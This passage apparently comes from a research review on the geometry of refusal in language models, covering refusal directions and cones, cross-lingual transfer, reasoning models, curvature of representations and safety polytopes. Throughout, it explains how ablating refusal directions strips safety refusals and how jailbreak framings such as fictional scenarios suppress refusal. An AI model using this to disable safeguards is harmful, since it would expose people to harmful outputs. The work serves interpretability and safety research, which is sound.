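A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps toward passing both tests while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. In seven models, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means or better, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 40% less on average.

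The researchers then extended the search to refusal cones, in which every direction has to control refusal. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it at random, one at a time. All the models they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have more room for such directions because their activations have more entries. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 has 5,120, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

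The vectors that span a cone are perpendicular but not necessarily independent, because a later layer can copy information from one direction to another. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the cosine between the model's activations and the other at any of the layers examined. They added this condition to the training and still found several refusal directions. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones. The later directions were less effective, but still much more effective than random vectors.

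In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating one. Ablating four or more also suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions belong to different refusal mechanisms.

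The researchers trained every direction to reproduce the same example answers and refusals, which they had generated by steering with the difference in means. This is a weakness because it could make the new directions more similar in effect than they would otherwise be. The researchers acknowledge that more varied examples might reveal further mechanisms.

### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how several directions can contribute to one refusal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. If h is an activation before this training, they approximated the corresponding activation afterwards by a linear map:

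h(after) ≈ Wh + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. The main directions of W − I therefore show what training changed. Pan and colleagues call the space these directions span the safety residual space and measure its size by effective rank.

After ordinary fine-tuning on example refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer. The number of directions therefore depends on the layer and the training method, even for the same starting model.

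The largest direction, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted refusal accurately in the later layers. When they removed it, the model lost its ability to refuse. They interpreted the smaller directions by tracing each one back to the words that contributed most to it, and forward to the dominant direction at layer 25. The table shows four directions at layer 14 for one jailbreak prompt that the researchers wrote.

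| Direction at layer 14 | Words that contributed most | Contribution to the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | The parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The first direction responds to the harmful subject and contributes most to refusal. The second responds to fictional framing and makes refusal less likely. The sixth matches a type of jailbreak that sets up an imaginary scenario and asks for a cheerful reply. Removing the sixth direction made the model stop refusing that type of jailbreak, but the model still refused the others.

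Several directions with different meanings can therefore contribute to one dominant direction. In this experiment, the directions differed mostly in the style of the jailbreak, not the kind of harm. This may partly reflect the training data, which consisted largely of jailbreaks. The method also can't detect features the model had before safety training, such as an ability to recognise toxic content, because training would not need to change them.

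### How many directions are needed at once

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a researcher must use together to control refusal. They extended both interventions from one direction to k directions. Addition adds a weighted sum of the k directions, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in the space they span.

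For each k, they measured steerability, the share of responses that changed as intended and were still coherent. S(k) stands for this share. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if, for both addition and ablation,

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k below t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k of t or more

For example, if steerability were 50% with one direction, 75% with two and 95% with three or five, the steering dimensionality would be three. Steerability also has to level off at a high value, because a plateau at 20% would mean that the chosen directions don't control the behaviour reliably.

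Wang, Miehling and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using sets of one, two, three and five directions. They compared refusal triggered by safety training, the usual response to a harmful request, with general refusal. General refusal includes, for example, a model declining to explain nuclear fusion because its instructions tell it to decline everything.

For safety refusals, they took the differences between the activations for 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. For general refusals, they used 200 pairs of responses to harmless questions, each pair containing a refusal and a helpful answer. They extracted directions from each set of differences in three ways. The first, k-means, sorts the differences into k groups and uses each group's average as a direction, so with k = 1 it gives the ordinary difference in means. The second is singular value decomposition. The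 third, principal component analysis, does the same after subtracting the average difference.

They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on four sets of 50 prompts:

| Requests | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Harmful | None |
| Harmful | Refuse harmful requests |
| Harmful | Refuse every request |
| Harmless | Refuse every request |

One direction was enough to control safety refusals. It induced refusal almost as well as five did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests whether or not the model was instructed to refuse them. In Qwen, a single direction worked whether it came from K-means, singular value decomposition or principal component analysis. In Llama, only the first two methods worked well. Principal component analysis may have done worse because it subtracts the average difference, which is the direction Arditi and colleagues used.

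Five directions were not enough to control general refusals. In Llama, steerability with K-means levelled off after three directions, but ablation remained ineffective on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, ablation affected refusal but also made many responses incoherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusals also did little to stop general refusals.

The five directions obtained by each method failed, but a search by gradient descent might find better ones, so these results do not prove that general refusal needs more than five directions. The directions for safety refusals come from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, while those for general refusals come from activations at the end of a finished response. The second set may therefore describe text that contains a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When a model declines a harmless question because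 of its instructions, stopping the refusal might also require disrupting instruction-following itself, which could explain why Qwen became incoherent.

Other work also finds that safety refusals differ from other kinds of refusal. When Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were, for example, incomplete or beyond their abilities. The difference is less clear when directions are added. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a direction for refusals due to missing knowledge with one for safety refusals. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, and the choice of direction mainly affected the reason they gave.

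### Why five-dimensional cones and one-dimensional control are compatible

A five-dimensional refusal cone is consistent with a steering dimensionality of 1. The cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that each control refusal on their own, while steering dimensionality is the number of directions a researcher has to use at once.

Two invented models, whose activations each have two entries, x and y, show the difference. Both have harmless requests at (0, 0). Model A refuses if x + y is above 4, and its harmful requests are at (3, 3). Model B refuses if x or y is above 1, and its harmful requests are at (4, 0) and (0, 4).

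| Intervention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 5 along x, along y or anywhere between | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmless requests |
| Ablate x | (0, 3): complies | (0, 4): still refuses |
| Ablate y | (3, 0): complies | (4, 0): still refuses |
| Ablate the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 0): complies | (2, −2) and (−2, 2): still refuses both |
| Ablate x and y together | (0, 0): complies | (0, 0): complies |

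In model A, every direction from x to y passes both tests, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. Its steering dimensionality is still 1, because any one of these directions is enough to stop all refusals. In model B, no single direction stops all refusals, so the model has no refusal cone and its steering dimensionality is 2.

Model A bases refusal on a single number, x + y. Steering along many different directions affects refusal because each one changes that sum. Finding a cone of directions that control refusal therefore does not show that a model bases its final decision on more than one number.

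A model like A would also have weaker directions in larger cones. The squared cosines between any fixed direction and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. In a five-dimensional cone, at least one of the five perpendicular vectors must have a squared cosine of 0.2 or less with the direction that decides refusal. If the refusal signal lies entirely along the deciding direction, ablating that vector once removes at most 20% of the signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found a decline of this kind, but they ablated at every layer and real models are not linear, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

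Their independent directions are also compatible with a single final signal. In model A, x and y could come from separate parts of the network, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one. The stronger effect of ablating several directions together is therefore good evidence that several sources contribute to refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model adds up their contributions before deciding. Pan and colleagues found several directions feeding a dominant one, which suggests that a model can do this.

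### The same direction in other languages

Another way to test whether refusal has a common direction is to compute the direction in one language and apply it in another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Models refused most of the harmful prompts in every language except Yoruba, where three models complied with 57–83% of them, compared with 0.4–10% in English.

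Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages that the models had previously handled safely. Adding a direction reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

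The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why they were interchangeable. But the harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters outside English. The silhouette score measures this separation by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one, and is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. A model can have the right refusal direction in a language but activate it too weakly because it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly. The score is an imperfect guide to safety, because the model refused far less often in Yoruba than in German, even though Yoruba scored higher, at 0.32.

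Yoruba was the only language in this study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. Without steering, the model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. When compliance starts this high, ablation can't raise it much, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

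Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A rise from 88% to 94%, for example, would close half the gap, so Δ would be 0.5. If ablating a direction lowers compliance, Δ is negative.

The English direction worked well in all three languages, and the Belarusian one in all but Bashkir, where Δ was only 0.13. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were much weaker, even in their own languages. Ablating the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged, and ablating the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, a Δ of about −1.3.

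Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. However, the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, closing about 63% of the gap to full compliance. There is still reason to expect weak directions from such languages. If a model answers most harmful prompts, the difference in means mainly compares harmful and harmless requests that the model answers, so it may contain little information about refusal.

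Adding the English direction restored only some of the missing refusals, lowering compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that English activations can restore refusal in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba without training data in those languages, but that the transfer fails or reverses under some conditions.

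Ablation can also transfer between languages whose refusal directions are not parallel. In Ivanova's experiments, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, yet ablating the English direction also worked in Bashkir and Tajik. This fits the distinction between a signal's source and its use, since the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may vary by language even if the later layers respond to the same refusal direction in all of them. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, likewise found that harmfulness often remains linearly readable in low-resource languages even when it fails to trigger refusal.

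### Refusal after a chain of thought

Ordinary chat models start answering immediately, so whether they refuse must be determined by the end of the prompt. Reasoning models first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and whether they refuse can be determined while they write it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, the standard deviation of the scores was much lower among answers from the same chain than among all answers to the same prompt. Whether a model refuses is therefore not always settled by the end of the prompt.

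When the decision forms differs between models. The researchers examined prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought. In a small Llama model that learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which its developers trained to reason about safety policies, the decision formed more gradually.

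Yamaguchi and colleagues then ablated a single refusal direction. All four models complied with more harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. Ablation also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks, typically by 5–30% of their original value. These directions therefore meet Wollschläger and colleagues' standard, that ablating a refusal direction should leave harmless behaviour intact, less fully.

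Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the same distilled Llama model by subtracting the refusal direction, and separated the effect on the chain of thought from the effect on the answer. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the final answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
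| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

With the original chain in place, steering often failed, probably because the chain still contained reasons to refuse. With the rewritten chain, the model complied in almost half of the cases even without further steering. The direction therefore affects refusal both by changing the activations during the answer and by changing the chain that precedes it.

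A single direction was enough for 94% of the requests when it could act in both ways, but not when Yang, Meier and colleagues held the chain fixed. The number of directions needed therefore depends on what else can change. The researchers used only one model and did not test which sentences in the chain mattered.

### Why control of refusal does not give the shape of harmfulness

A model can represent harmfulness in a complicated way and still refuse through a single direction. On the plane from the first section, weapons requests had x above 4, fraud requests had y above 4, and no straight line separated them from the harmless requests. Suppose a later layer sets a third number, z, to 1 if x or y is above 4 and to 0 otherwise, and the model refuses if z is above 0.5. Increasing z causes refusal, and ablating it prevents refusal. A steering experiment would find one direction, although the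 safe region at the earlier layer has two boundaries.

The same would be true if the earlier layer represented harms as a tree or a curved surface, as long as the model turned that into one refusal signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe refusal as downstream of recognising harm. Refusal may have a simple shape because the model usually has to make only one decision, whether to comply.

Several refusal directions also need not correspond to several kinds of harm. Some of the directions that Pan and colleagues found concerned fictional framing or mentions of ChatGPT, and models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm.

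To learn about harmfulness from steering, researchers need to measure something other than refusal. Zhao and colleagues did this by steering along the harmfulness direction and asking the model whether a request could cause harm. But a yes-or-no answer gives little information about the shape of the representation, because it changes only when the activation crosses a threshold. A straight path and a curved path from a harmless request to an extremely harmful one could both change the answer from "no" to "yes". To tell the paths apart, an experiment would have to measure degrees of harm along the way, such as the severity the model assigns to each intermediate point.

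## Evidence that the representation is curved

Researchers have good evidence of curved representations for weekdays, ages and numbers. For harm and refusal, the evidence of curvature is mainly low-dimensional plots of activations, and a model with a straight harmfulness direction could produce similar plots.

### Pictures of refusal

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied six small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families. They ran harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and recorded the activation at the last token of each formatted prompt. They then reduced the activations to a few coordinates with three methods, called PCA (principal component analysis), t-SNE and UMAP. For each picture they computed a separation score, the generalized discrimination value (GDV):

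GDV = (average distance within a class − average distance between classes) / √D

D is the number of coordinates, each of which the researchers first rescaled to the same spread. A score of 0 means the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives the range across the six models, each at its best layer.

| Method | GDV |
|---|---|
| PCA | −0.40 to −0.51 |
| t-SNE | −0.60 to −0.73 |
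| UMAP | −0.65 to −0.89 |

Hildebrandt and colleagues used three methods, and PCA, the only linear one, separated the classes least well. They concluded that refusal is nonlinear. They also saw harmful instructions split into sub-clusters in one Qwen model. They did not train a classifier on the activations or steer the models.

A paper by other researchers, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), cites the study as showing that refusal activations form "a complex manifold".

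### What each method does to distances

PCA rotates the data and keeps the coordinates with the most variation. Straight lines stay straight, and the distance between two points never increases. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so if the activations vary more in other directions, it can discard a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests.

Even when PCA keeps that direction, the GDV can be modest. Suppose the first coordinate of a picture has one value for every harmful request and another for every harmless one, while the second is normal noise unrelated to harm. A straight boundary makes no mistakes, yet the GDV is −0.45, in the middle of the range for PCA. If another method pulls each class into a single point, so that both coordinates separate the classes, the GDV improves to −1, even though a linear probe was already perfect.

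t-SNE tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead of distances. It converts the distance d(i, j) between two activations into the probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour:

p(j given i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²) over all other points k)

The width σᵢ depends on how crowded the data are around point i. t-SNE then arranges the points in the plane and uses a different formula to compute their neighbour probabilities there, so that these match the original ones as closely as possible.

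Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce a perfectly clustered picture. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture. Random variation in thousands of dimensions has roughly this effect, because each request differs from all the others in its own way.

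UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and then draws the resulting network. Linked points attract one another and other points repel. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) explains that this is why both UMAP and t-SNE tend to pull existing clusters apart. According to *InfoClus* (2025), both methods preserve local structure by distorting larger distances. A bend or gap in the picture therefore may not exist in the activations. Bergam and colleagues' proof covers only t-SNE, but they cite earlier experiments in which UMAP also misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters.

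We would expect t-SNE and UMAP to score higher whether or not refusal is linear. Two compact, well-separated clusters are the easiest kind to divide with a straight boundary. To challenge the view that models encode refusal linearly, Hildebrandt and colleagues would have needed to show that a nonlinear classifier beats a linear one on new activations.

The sub-clusters are also weak evidence of curvature, because the data may just vary along several straight directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for harmful requests in each task, and a single direction accounted for 79.7% of the set. Accounting for mistaken refusals of harmless requests took considerably more directions, but that isn't evidence of curvature, because a flat space can have any number of dimensions.

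It is also uncertain whether the plots show refusal. In the smallest Qwen model, PCA separated the classes best at the first layer, where a difference in punctuation between AdvBench and Alpaca could be enough to separate them. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a similar case. Three forms of matched prompts were already separable at layer 1, but the difference in means between refused and answered prompts did not predict refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 until layer 31.

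### Steering around the week

Wurgaft and colleagues found stronger evidence of curvature when they compared a model's activations for weekdays with its answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", recorded activations at layer 28 and used PCA to reduce them to 64 coordinates. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, then fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) through the points in calendar order.

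They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. Each answer is a set of probabilities for the seven days, plus one for everything else, and the researchers averaged these by correct answer too. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days, so the seven averages again form a loop in calendar order.

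To steer from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either a straight or a curved path. On the straight path, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. On the curved path, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday.

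If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday fails because it cuts across the circle. Its midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87). The midpoint is near the centre of the circle, where the model's activations do not normally lie.

The researchers repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. The table compares distances between activations with distances along the behaviour curve. It also gives the total deviation from that curve during steering, and lower values mean more natural predictions.

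| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The steering comparison favours the curve because the curve is built to pass through the Tuesday and Wednesday averages. A zigzag of straight segments between neighbouring days would have the same advantage, so the result shows only that the averages do not lie on a straight line and that this affects the model's answers.

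A reverse experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted activation curve as a target. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight path.

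Fitting the spline requires labels and a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by training a small network to map activations so that distances between the mapped activations match the Hellinger distances between the model's predictions. It then steered along the shortest paths under the learned distances. On weekdays, these paths deviated from natural predictions by 0.0085, compared with 0.1014 for the straight path. They also did better than the straight path on months, but worse on letters and ages.

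In this study, the spline had almost no advantage over the straight path on weekdays (0.1011 against 0.1014). This is only weak evidence against Wurgaft and colleagues, because neither path steered well. Only 29% of the weekday paths of either kind ended with the intended day as the most probable answer. The comparison with the learned paths was uneven, since the learned method replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

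### A curve that linear probes can read

*The Shape of Beliefs* provides a second case. Llama 3.2 1B reads a long list of random integers, for example from a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and learns to predict numbers with about the same distribution. As the mean goes from 300 to 700, the model's activations follow a curve. Steering along a fitted spline kept the standard deviation of the predictions close to the intended 100, while the straight-line steering described earlier did not.

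The researchers also trained linear probes to identify which of nine means the model had inferred. The probes were 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last, even though the activations lay on a curve. However, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked only on nearby pairs. Distinguishing means along the whole curve therefore required a set of straight boundaries rather than a single direction.

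A curved representation of harm would therefore not prevent a linear monitor from working.

### Curveball steering

Weekdays and means have a known order, which most behaviours lack. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, developed a method that needs only examples with and without the behaviour. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which replaces the ordinary dot product of two activations with

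k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

This has the effect of adding squares, cubes and products of the entries as extra coordinates. With one entry, p = 2 and γ = 1, for example, (xy + 1)² is the dot product of (x², √2x, 1) and (y², √2y, 1). A straight path in the new coordinates can be a curve in the original ones. The method has five steps:

1. Collect activations for both classes and subtract their overall average.
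2. Compute k for every pair of activations and run PCA on the resulting matrix. This gives each activation h a short list of new coordinates, φ(h).
3. Average the new coordinates for each class, subtract one average from the other and rescale the difference to length 1. Call the result z.
4. At every token the model generates, compute φ(h), add αz, and convert the result back to an activation. No exact inverse of φ exists, so the researchers approximate it from the training activations.
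5. Add back the part of h that the new coordinates did not capture.

Together, the last two steps give

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + (h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)))

Raval and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test four behaviours relevant to safety: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They did not test harmful requests or refusal. The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour.

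| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, linear | 16 | 15 | 21 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | 47 | 28 | 17 | 24 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, linear | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | 14.9 | 6.7 | 93.4 | 25.4 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons, with a median gain of 12.5 points. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Phi, but it reflects the weakness of the baseline as much as Curveball's strength, because linear steering hardly worked for any behaviour in that model. In open-ended answers, which another language model rated for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, Curveball won three comparisons, tied one and lost four. For rudeness in Llama, it raised the score by 26.1 points out of 100, while linear steering raised it by 85.7.

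A gain over linear steering is also indirect evidence of curvature, because Curveball adjusts the direction and size of its push to each activation. That would help even if the activations formed several flat clusters that each needed a different push. Raval and colleagues found clusters of this kind for corrigibility.

They also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained networks to compress activations to a few coordinates and reconstruct the activations from them. For pairs of points, they then divided the shortest distance along the reconstructed surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. They took ratios well above 1 as evidence against flat geometry. But the two distances are in different units. If the network reconstructs an activation by multiplying the compressed coordinates by 3, the surface is flat and every ratio is 3. The method also lengthens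 paths through areas where the trained networks disagree, so sparse data can raise the ratio too.

### Three claims about curvature

Researchers who call a representation curved may mean that the activations lie on a curved surface, that the boundary between two classes is curved, or that the model computes with the curvature, so that its behaviour depends on position along the surface. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses "curvature" in a fourth sense, for how sharply the model's loss bends as activations change.

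Data can be curved without the boundary between classes being curved, and the reverse is also possible. If points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate the upper half from the lower half. If points fill a flat disc, separating the centre from the rim takes a curved boundary. In either case, the later layers might not use the coordinate that distinguishes the classes.

| Claim | Other concepts | Harm |
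|---|---|---|
| The data lie on a curved surface | Good evidence for averages of weekdays, months, letters, ages and inferred means | Not shown |
| The class boundary is curved | Not the subject of these studies | Not shown |
| The model computes with the curvature | Supported by steering and by the reverse experiment | Not tested |

Cao and colleagues' linear probes already made almost no mistakes, so their nonlinear probe cannot show whether the boundary is curved. Testing nonlinear monitors on harder data could be more informative, but even a clear advantage over linear ones would not establish a curved boundary. A nonlinear classifier would also beat a linear one on a safety polytope, which has only flat faces.

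As for the third claim, Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal as a concept to study in future work. Their method relied on answers that state the concept directly, such as the name of a day, but a refusal does not show how harmful a request is.

### A test with levels of severity

Severity is a good candidate for a curved coordinate of harm because it has an order. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) provides a useful template for the test items. It covers six categories of harm at three levels of intended severity each, plus four reference outcomes: a ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and one hundred deaths. Comparisons between pairs of harms place all 22 items on one scale.

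To look for curvature, researchers could write requests at five levels of severity within each topic. Requests about poisoning, for example, would differ only in how much damage would follow. Each request would need a harmless counterpart with the same numbers and similar wording. Otherwise a curve might only reflect the difference between "one person" and "one hundred people", which a model also represents in harmless requests, such as those about feeding people.

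The researchers would average the activations at the request's last token for each level, then measure how far a middle level lies from the line between its neighbours. Noise alone produces some distance. If the estimated deviation has a typical error of 0.02 in each of 4,096 entries, the error has a length of 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28, which is larger than the true bend of 0.69 in the earlier example of three severity levels. To reduce the effect of noise, the researchers can estimate the deviation separately from two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors then mostly cancel, so the result should be about 0.69² = 0.48, with a typical error of about 0.06, whereas it should be close to 0 if there is no bend.

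A bend in the averages would support only the first claim. A smooth curve should also predict, better than a line or a zigzag, a severity level that the researchers left out when fitting it, preferably on a new topic. If each topic bends in a different direction, there is no single severity curve.

Steering would test the third claim. Researchers could move the activation from a mild request to an extreme one along a straight path, a zigzag and a curve fitted without the middle levels. At each step, they would ask the model whether the request is worse than each reference outcome. If the model uses a curved severity scale, its judgements should pass through the levels in order on the curve, but jump or become inconsistent on the straight path. If the straight path works just as well, a single direction is enough to control severity, even if the averages lie on a curve.

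## Regions fitted around safe or unsafe states

Researchers can fit a region using examples labelled only as safe or unsafe, without an ordered scale such as severity. Some draw a boundary around safe text and flag everything outside it, while others draw boundaries around known harms and allow everything else.

### How the safety polytope works

Chen and colleagues took their approach from reinforcement learning, where an agent can maximise a reward while keeping certain other quantities below fixed limits. Earlier work showed how to learn such limits from examples of safe behaviour, expressing them as linear functions of suitable features. Chen and colleagues apply this method to a language model's activations.

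An encoder first turns the activation h into 16,384 features, f = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalises feature activity, so that most features stay at or near zero. Each of the K faces then has a direction φₖ and a limit ξₖ, and the amount by which an example exceeds the limit is

vₖ = φₖ·f − ξₖ

An example is inside the polytope if no vₖ is positive. With [u]₊ for the larger of u and 0, the main part of the training loss is

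loss for a safe example = [κ + v₁]₊ + … + [κ + v_K]₊

loss for an unsafe example = [κ − v_z]₊

The margin κ is positive. A safe example has to stay at least κ below every limit, but an unsafe example only has to exceed one limit, number z, by κ. The encoder, directions and limits are learned together from the safe and unsafe labels.

The algorithm chooses z separately for each unsafe example. It first assigns each example to the limit it exceeds most, then moves randomly chosen examples to other limits they also exceed, until the examples are spread widely enough across the faces. The target is half the maximum entropy, which is the entropy of an even spread across √K of the K faces, or about seven faces when K is 50.

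### A polytope with two faces

Suppose the encoder gives two features, x and y, and the limits are 2x + y ≤ 8 and x + 2y ≤ 8.

| Request | Point (x, y) | 2x + y | x + 2y | Nearest safe point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | Already inside |
| Weapons | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 | (4, 0) |
| Fraud | (0, 6) | 6 | 12 | (0, 4) |
| Weapons and fraud | (4, 4) | 12 | 12 | (2.67, 2.67) |

With κ = 1, the harmless request at (1, 2) has a loss of 0 because it is 4 below the first limit and 3 below the second. A harmless request at (2, 3) would have a loss of 1 because it would be 1 below the first limit and exactly on the second, and training would push the second face outwards.

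To steer an unsafe activation, Chen and colleagues look for the point inside the polytope that minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the activation's entries. The last column of the table shows the result if the encoder leaves positive values unchanged. The weapons request needs a change only in x, the fraud request only in y, and the combined request in both.

In a real model, Chen and colleagues approximate this point by taking 100 gradient steps for each token at a single layer. The steps balance keeping the change small against bringing the activation within the limits, so the result may not be exactly the nearest safe point.

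### Do the faces correspond to kinds of harm?

Chen and colleagues trained polytopes on BeaverTails without the 14 category labels, then checked whether individual faces had specialised using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Without the encoder, a single face could be strongly associated with eight categories at once, but strong associations were more often limited to isolated categories when the encoder was included.

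They also masked words in texts about child abuse and measured how much each face's output changed. One face responded most to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

Part of this specialisation comes from the method. The training algorithm spreads unsafe examples across faces, so a polytope tends to use several faces even if one would be enough. Chen and colleagues also divided each category's mutual information by its highest value, so a face can score near 1 for a category it detects poorly if no other face does much better. However, the spreading rule does not use category labels, so any match between faces and categories must come from similarities among the examples.

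### Detection and steering results

For detection, a polytope with many faces did little better than a single face. The table gives accuracy on all BeaverTails categories together.

| Classifier | Llama-2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Full polytope | 82.2% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Ordinary neural network of similar size | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

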